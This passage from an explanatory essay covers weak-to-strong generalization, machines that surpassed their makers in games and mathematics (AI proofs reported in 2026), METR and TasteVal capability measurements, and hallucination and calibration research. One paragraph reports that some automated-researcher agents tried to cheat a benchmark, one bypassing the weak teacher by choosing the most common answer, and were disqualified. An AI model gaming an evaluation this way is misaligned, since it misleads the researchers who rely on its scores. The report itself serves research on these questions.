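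In the denoising test, each expert knew a random fifth of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. About 20 experts would be expected to answer any given question correctly, while the other 80 spread their mistakes over many names. But anyone who counted the experts' answers could also have found the most common one, so the model did not have to outperform its sources' pooled answers.

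Selection does not need a low temperature, because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Both score 50% on a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptography questions. If each writes only about their own subject, a perfect imitator scores 90% on both. The proof that a perfect imitator cannot outscore the best person it imitates does not apply here, because it assumes that both people are equally likely to have written about any question.

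Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator of two experts, a and b, can beat them both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a and r_b are the rewards that the two experts' answers to a question would earn, g_a and g_b are the probabilities that each expert wrote the example, and E is the average over the test questions. The expert who writes more about a question must therefore tend to be the one who answers it better. In the experiment, the program divided the graph into 5,000 areas and controlled how much each expert kept to familiar areas. With enough experts who mostly kept to familiar areas, a model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

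### Answering what no expert could

Generalisation requires the model to connect facts. Suppose one expert knows that Orla Venn is married to Tomas Reil, and another knows that Tomas Reil was born in Korvath. Neither can say where Orla Venn's spouse was born. This is a two-hop question, because answering it takes two steps through the graph.

For this test, Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on single facts and on 80,000 two-hop facts that lay within one expert's knowledge, which showed it the form of such questions. They then tested it on two-hop questions whose facts came from different experts. The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common birthplace, would have scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised the model's score to 37%.

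The model did much better when it could write out the intermediate step, scoring over 60%. Once it had written "Tomas Reil", it only needed to recall a fact that one expert knew, so the task changed from generalisation to selection. Much of the difficulty was therefore in making the connection without writing it down.

No single expert could have given these answers, but a person who had read everything the experts wrote could have. Such connections can still be valuable, because nobody reads everything. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers, with thick blood, while another group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, which neither group of papers had suggested, and a later clinical trial gave his idea some support. Swanson's proposal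 needed that trial, whereas the fictional graph already contained every answer. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", so it does not explain how a model might learn something absent from all its sources.

### A strong student with one weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a student that was more capable than its teacher from the start. They used this setup as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and called its score the ceiling.

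The performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses how close the student came to that ceiling:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a value of 0 means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means the student has closed the gap completely. A negative value means the student did worse than its teacher.

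The students beat their teachers in almost every case, but by very different amounts. The strongest student was GPT-4 before it was trained as a chatbot, and the weakest teachers were far smaller models.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
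| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the weakest teachers, but over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Using models of intermediate size as a chain of teachers |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on relevant text without labels |

The confidence method adds a reward for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was less useful when teacher and student were close in ability, and no method worked for every task. The research group EleutherAI later tried several alternatives, but only the confidence method showed signs of helping consistently.

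### Why the student does not copy every mistake

These results are compatible with the argument that a perfect imitator of one teacher would be exactly as good as that teacher, because the students trained on limited data. Burns and colleagues point out that unlimited training on the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. When the gap in ability was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify that moment.

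Some errors are also hard for a student to learn. If the truth is a straight line, the teacher's labels wobble around it, and the student can draw only straight lines, then the student cannot reproduce the wobble and may end up closer to the truth than the labels are. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a similar result for predicting numerical values. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the student's misfit, which is its remaining error on the teacher's labels. If the teacher's average squared error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, so disagreeing with a teacher does not always help.

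Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can outperform its teacher even when both have exactly the same design. In their analysis, both models fit a simple linear formula, and the student can do better if it trains on an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. It learns too little from too few labels, and with too many it may also learn the teacher's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in performance in language models trained on too many labels.

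*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) reports that, in the best cases, the student's error in a simplified network scales as the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error by a factor of 10 then reduces the student's by a factor of 100. Under other conditions in the same model, the student does no better than its teacher.

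### What the student already knew

Large language models can outperform their weaker teachers mainly because they have already learned a great deal from predicting ordinary text in pre-training. Burns and colleagues argue that the weak labels mainly show the student which of its abilities to use. Similarly, a chemist with poor French could learn what a French chemistry exam requires from a few badly marked examples, and then outscore the person who marked them.

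Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two language models saved at successive points in pre-training (154 of one and 317 of the other). For each copy, they trained only a simple final layer on a weak teacher's labels. Only the later copies beat the teacher, and their scores rose before levelling off. Since the labels did not change the rest of the network, the improvement across copies must have come from pre-training. The tests covered only judgments of whether chatbot replies were helpful or harmless, so the pattern may differ for mathematics or programming.

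The teacher can contribute knowledge as well as directions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that students improved less when their teachers were more similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Part of the gain came from knowledge the teacher had and the student lacked. So the student was combining that knowledge with its own, much as the chess models combined the moves of many players.

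A student that beats its weak teacher has not exceeded all its makers, since many of the people who wrote its pre-training text could do the tasks well. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage, and it may have made their results look better than they would for abilities that no person has shown in writing. A fair test of whether a student can exceed all its makers would need a task that none of the people who wrote its training text could do well.

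### Better labels and automated researchers

Later work has tried to keep bad labels from the student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, and uses the weak labels selectively. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the confidence method produced a PGR of −11%, meaning the student did worse than its teacher. The selective method raised the PGR to 15%. On science questions the improvement was smaller, from 61% to 65%.

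Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead judge the teacher's labels from activity inside the teacher's network. They train a small network to predict from this activity whether each label is right, and keep only the labels it rates most reliable. They used this filter on chess puzzles in a chain of increasingly large models, each teaching the next. The first teacher solved 6.9% of the puzzles, and the last student solved 48.2%. The same model solved 40.0% when trained instead on an equal number of official solutions.

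Surprisingly, filtered answers from weak teachers beat official ones, partly because some official solutions were not the best moves. When the filter kept a move that the database marked as wrong, Stockfish often rated it above the official one. But these disputed moves made up less than 5% of the labels, and in a version without the chain, replacing them with official moves lowered the student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the gain came from which puzzles the filter selected. The filter was trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the weakest model was not the only source of information in the chain.

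AI agents have also improved the methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. One of their less successful methods, with a PGR of 0.62, estimated the epiplexity of each training example and relied less on labels from which the student had learned little.

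The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct answers. Like the results of Ashby's chess games, these scores gave them information the weak teacher did not have. Some agents tried to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one ignored the teacher on a mathematics task and had the student choose the most common answer, because that was usually right. The researchers disqualified such entries.

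The methods' performance on new tasks is better evidence of their value. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result there. One of the agents' leading methods produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out enough of what the larger model knew, but they also note that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

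All these scores depend on correct answers that the researchers already had and needed in order to train the ceiling model and measure how far the student had surpassed its teacher. They could not calculate a PGR for a task that no person or program can check, so a student that had surpassed everyone might be hard to tell from one that was confidently wrong.

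## The record of machines that outdid the people who built them

The clearest cases of machines outdoing their makers come from games and mathematics, because people in those fields can judge results they couldn't produce themselves. Anyone who knows the rules of a game can see who has won, and a mathematician can check a proof she could never have found.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel was one of the first people to write a program that learned to beat its own programmer at checkers. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reports that this took 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Samuel gave the program the rules, an incomplete list of features that might matter, such as mobility, and a "sense of direction", which was a fixed preference for having more pieces than the opponent. The program had to learn whether each of the listed features was good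 or bad, and how much each one mattered.

The program learned in two ways. First, it saved positions together with the scores it had calculated for them by looking several moves ahead. When a later search ended at a saved position, the program could use the stored score, so it effectively searched further ahead. Second, it played against a copy of itself. One copy, Alpha, compared its immediate estimate of each position with the estimate it reached by looking ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer together. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes could no longer improve its play. Alpha could learn from every move, whereas Ashby's designer received at most one bit of information per game.

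In 1962 the program won a well-publicized game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut. One game proves little, and Samuel himself wrote in a second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), that a much improved version was "still unable to outplay checker masters". The program had surpassed its maker, but he was only one man and not an expert at the game.

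### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned partly from records of games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced the following year, learned from no human games.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network took a Go position and estimated the probability of each possible move and who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network then guided better searches, which produced better moves for further training.

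After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of professionals' standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that professionals did not use. Yet it was slow to learn about ladders, a simple chasing pattern that people teach to beginners.

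AlphaZero applied almost the same method to three games, with a separate network for each. DeepMind published these results in 2018:

| Game | Strong program it overtook | Training time needed to overtake it | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 2 hours | Won 91% of games against Elmo |
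| Go | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee | 30 hours | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times are slightly misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. During play, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Its advantage therefore came from judgment rather than speed, which is what Ashby had asked about in 1952. DeepMind's team supplied the rules, search method, network design and computing power, and the program developed that judgment by playing. At these games it exceeded its makers and every other human player, including the people whose knowledge of chess had gone into Stockfish.

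### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero could not explain its moves, so its results are evidence only of capability. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked but could learn. They searched the network for patterns of activity that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line of play from worse alternatives. As candidates for new chess concepts, they kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that human games did not explain well.

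Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people did not already have but can grasp.

Four players are too few to measure the effect precisely, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unfamiliar kinds of position. Still, the players applied what they had learned to new cases, which is one part of understanding. Researchers, not AlphaZero, extracted the concepts and chose the examples, and the grandmasters had to work out for themselves why the moves were good. Encouragingly, the study shows that a machine's makers can sometimes learn some of what it has learned, but it does not show that the machine understood chess.

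### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid has more pairs at some longer distances. Most points in a large grid have four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size reduces the distance of 5 to 1, which gives about 6n pairs one unit apart.

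A distance gives even more pairs if its square can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways. With the best choices, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The conjecture lasted for 80 years and became one of the best-known open problems in geometry.

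In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people working with Codex, another OpenAI system, then improved the presentation.

Nine mathematicians then checked the argument and published a shorter version of it. Their paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), explains that Erdős's grid can be seen as a set of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new construction uses larger number systems of the same general kind, and in outline it works like this:

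1. Each number in the larger system has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in its own plane. Keep the numbers whose coordinates all lie within some distance R of a centre, and plot only the first coordinate. This gives the set of points.
2. Find a set U of numbers whose coordinates all have length exactly 1. Adding a member of U to a number moves its plotted point by exactly one unit. If the number was not too close to the edge, the result is still in the collection, so the two points form a pair.
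3. The number of points is at most A^f, and twice the number of pairs is at least B^f, where A and B do not depend on f. If B is larger than A, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however large f becomes.

B is large enough only if U is large. In the simplified proof, U has at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f members, where r limits how thinly the system's whole numbers are spread and the mathematician can choose k. If r stays fixed while f grows, a large enough k makes the proof work. Number theorists already knew how to build endless towers of number systems in which r stays fixed as f grows, using a method that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964.

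Mathematicians had also already counted numbers like those in U, but within one fixed system, which contains too few of them. The new idea was to let the size of the system grow with the number of points. This idea emerges in part of the model's recorded reasoning, which includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look."

The explicit example that Alon and colleagues give has an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. But any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, soon raised it to 1.014. The true maximum is somewhere between 1.014 and 4/3, an upper limit that dates from 1984.

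Computers have checked the argument too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. This version assumes two older theorems, whose statements the researchers compared by hand with the original publications. A separate version of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two theorems.

### What experts said of the idea

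The mathematicians who studied the proof admired it but disagreed on how original it was. Noga Alon wrote that the model had done what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, thought it showed "original ingenious ideas". According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

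Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the model had extended Erdős's own construction. He thought people had missed the idea because it was unlikely that one person would spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, expect other number systems to help, and also know enough advanced number theory to find the right ones. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the result had taught mathematicians something new, since it revealed an unexpected use for number theory but introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

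Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, proposed a way to measure how hard such a discovery is. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t given a k-bit hint. Without the hint, she could still try all 2^k hints of that length, so the difficulty is something like 2^k + t. This is close to Ashby's idea that finding an answer means selecting it. Gowers suspected that a short series of hints would have been enough for this discovery: look for a counterexample, generalise the known construction, and try number systems of increasing size. He guessed that some earlier breakthroughs in geometry would have needed much longer hints.

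Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by persistence and luck. But he did not expect this distinction to protect mathematicians for long, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that people could not explain away as easier than expected.

The model exceeded its makers at OpenAI and everyone who had worked on the problem, though earlier mathematicians' theorems supplied most of the parts of its proof. The proof resembles Don Swanson's suggestion about fish oil, which also joined facts that specialists in separate fields already knew. But Swanson's connection was simple once he had noticed it, whereas the model also had to carry out a long and difficult argument.

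### The Jacobian conjecture

Another counterexample came two months later, this time to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns functions that move points in space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never flattens space, so it can be reversed near any point. The conjecture held that another polynomial function could then reverse it everywhere.

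On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had the company's Claude Fable 5 model working on the problem during the football World Cup final. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a friend at the University of Chicago, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. The model found a function F that sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

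y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³

3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y

2x − x³z − 3x²y

Baez (2026), a mathematical physicist, described how to check the counterexample. F's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Nobody who knows only the final point can tell which of the three it came from, so F has no inverse. A patient reader can check these three values with school arithmetic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the whole result with a proof checker.

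The formulas do not show where they came from. The mathematician Terence Tao tried to explain them on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but that nobody was likely to have found it by brute force. The model had therefore narrowed the search in some way, and people had to work out afterwards why the example existed. Mathew and Alpöge chose the problem, but mathematicians had failed to find the answer for 87 years.

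### The Unique Games Conjecture

Gowers's distinction between counterexamples and proofs became less comforting in October, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns problems for which computers can efficiently find good answers but probably not perfect ones.

Suppose someone wants to divide the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible are between people in different groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient way to do so would give an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture implies similar limits for many other optimisation problems.

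OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Her judgment is better evidence of originality than the unit distance result, because she knew what people had already tried. It also counts against the view that these models can only combine methods from the literature, although they still learned what a construction is from people's papers.

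### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero, which control how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

AI systems approached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October human experts worked through an AI proof of a weaker hypothesis, that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. On 20 November,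 Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

Alpöge contributed more than a prompt. In an excerpt from his announcement quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he recalls that he had secretly planned to work on the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From then on, he says, "Claude far outpaced me".

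The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that it proves the right statement and that several independent programs accept it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, records some of these checks. Sutherland counted 175,187 modules in the proof. Few experts had expected it so soon. Williams recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

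Yet people could not immediately say why the hypothesis is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Brian Conrad told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand.

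Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that name, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. Persiflage thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. Persiflage adds that Alpöge had not claimed the traditional kind of credit for the proof, and that throwing it away would have helped nobody. Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book off a library shelf, but withdrew the comparison because it made Alpöge sound too passive. Persiflage also says they do not know how to judge the achievement.

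Persiflage is right that proving and understanding have become separate, as this proof shows. Alpöge and Claude together proved what no mathematician had proved in 167 years, but they had not produced an explanation that other people could use, which is a large part of understanding. That may change, because Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly, as they did with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

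### Who made the discovery

People's contribution is harder to assess when their information may have reached the machine unintentionally. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

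Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them (*The New York Times*, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

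These statements are consistent with several explanations. The agents may have independently found what the Copenhagen team had found, as often happens among human scientists when everyone has access to the same data. If people at Anthropic chose where to look, the agents may have contributed mainly speed, and those people would deserve more of the credit. If information from Copenhagen had reached the agents, they would not have exceeded that team. Examining the enzyme system cannot settle the question, because it would be equally real in every case, but a full record of the instructions, the training data and the agents' steps might.

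Mathematicians had a similar dispute that month, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. A proof checker cannot determine where a proof's ideas came from, because it tests only whether the proof is valid.

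### Machines that improve machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines to be skilled at designing machines, not just at mathematics. Two studies from late 2026 measured parts of that skill.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. A model has a ten-hour horizon if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take them ten hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

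An increase from one hour to 27 is nearly five doublings, which would take about 17 months at METR's rate. It actually took 20 months, but the tasks changed in that time, so comparing the one-hour and 27-hour figures gives only an approximate rate. Both figures describe how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised. A model that fails half the time is useful mainly when someone can easily check its work. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the results on those tasks are less precise.

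A model that writes excellent code would still be a poor researcher if it ran the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment with eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. For each problem, the paper compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts.

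The model needed about 43% as much experimental computing power as the best human attempts for a comparable result, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The comparison was demanding because the best attempts on the eight problems could come from different experts. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held throughout, the models available in December 2025 were about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

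This result bears on the disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky. Chollet expected bottlenecks to slow AI research. One bottleneck is the supply of computing power for experiments, and a model that learns more from each experiment makes it less severe. However, using 43% as much computing power on eight problems does not make the whole field 2.3 times as fast, because research also involves choosing problems, building chips and training large models. The experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited also may not have included the strongest researchers at the leading companies.

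In both studies, models outdid individual people at parts of the work of building new models. Neither study tested whether a model could build a better successor from start to finish, or compared a model with a whole company that builds such models.

### Chosen tasks and inherited knowledge

Company announcements about problems solved by machines overstate what a typical attempt would achieve, because companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem while working through a collection of Erdős's problems. Someone who hears only about the solved problems cannot tell whether they were unusually suited to machines.

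Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that this doubt was reasonable about earlier results but thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis removes it. For decades people had named that problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could have picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. He also expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can test definitively, including improvements to AI. His first point is good, but it concerns a single mathematical problem. Success in mathematics alone cannot confirm his prediction, and Williams considers it possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

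Games and mathematics have clear tests of success, such as checkmate or a proof checker, that something like a wedding lacks. These tests make them good evidence, but also good material for training. Machines may therefore be furthest ahead where their lead is easiest to see, and that lead does not mean they are ahead of people in general.

None of these cases compared a machine with a large, well-coordinated group of experts, as Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence would. Many people had tried to prove Erdős's conjecture, but few had tried to disprove it, and they did not work as a team.

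The models that solved these problems had also learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics, so we cannot tell from the record how much of their success came from that training and how much they added. DeepMind removed this uncertainty for Go and chess by training its models without any human games. A comparable experiment in mathematics would train a model without the work of Golod, Shafarevich and their successors, then ask it how many pairs of points can be one unit apart.

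## Tests of whether machines recognise their own ignorance

A proof checker can catch a machine's mistakes in mathematics, but most questions have no such check. If a machine knows more than the people who consult it, they will often have to rely on it to tell them when it doesn't know something. Tae Wan Kim and Santiago Mejia, who teach business ethics, argue in *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Wisdom* (2019) that a machine able to recognise its own ignorance would show wisdom and not merely intelligence. Their example is the Socrates of Plato's *Apology*.

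Nobody has a test for wisdom, but recognising ignorance should have measurable effects. A machine that recognises its own ignorance should be less confident in answers that are more likely to be wrong. It should also decline to answer when it has too little information, and be able to say what is missing.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions and state their confidence in every answer:

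| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right answers, calibrated model | Right answers, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The overconfident model is off by 20 percentage points in the first row and 10 in the second, so its average calibration error is 15 points. The same standard applies to weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

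A well-calibrated model can be unreliable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model could get every question wrong and still be perfectly calibrated if it reported 0% confidence each time.

Language models have shown some calibration for years. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic compared the probabilities that models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. They also had models estimate the probability that their own answers were true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites this work as evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on such questions and carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Post-training can weaken this calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025)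 reproduces OpenAI's 2023 measurements, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning.

### Why training can reward bluffing

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and their 2025 paper, "Why Language Models Hallucinate", traces them to both stages of training.

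In pre-training, a model learns that a date usually follows the words "was born on", so it continues with a date even for a person it has no information about. It may spread its probability evenly over all 365 days, which accurately expresses its ignorance. But a reader sees only the one date the program picks, worded the same way whether its probability was high or low.

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by using the model as a judge, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They test the judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and show that

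model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model might make, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. False birthdays far outnumber true ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays. If the judge is wrong about 15% of the statements, a well-calibrated model will therefore produce falsehoods at least about 30% of the time. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, so what matters is how often each appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely be wrong about national capitals, which appear many times.

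*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes a stronger 2024 theorem by Xu and colleagues, that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. But they count any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, which would usually include an honest "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

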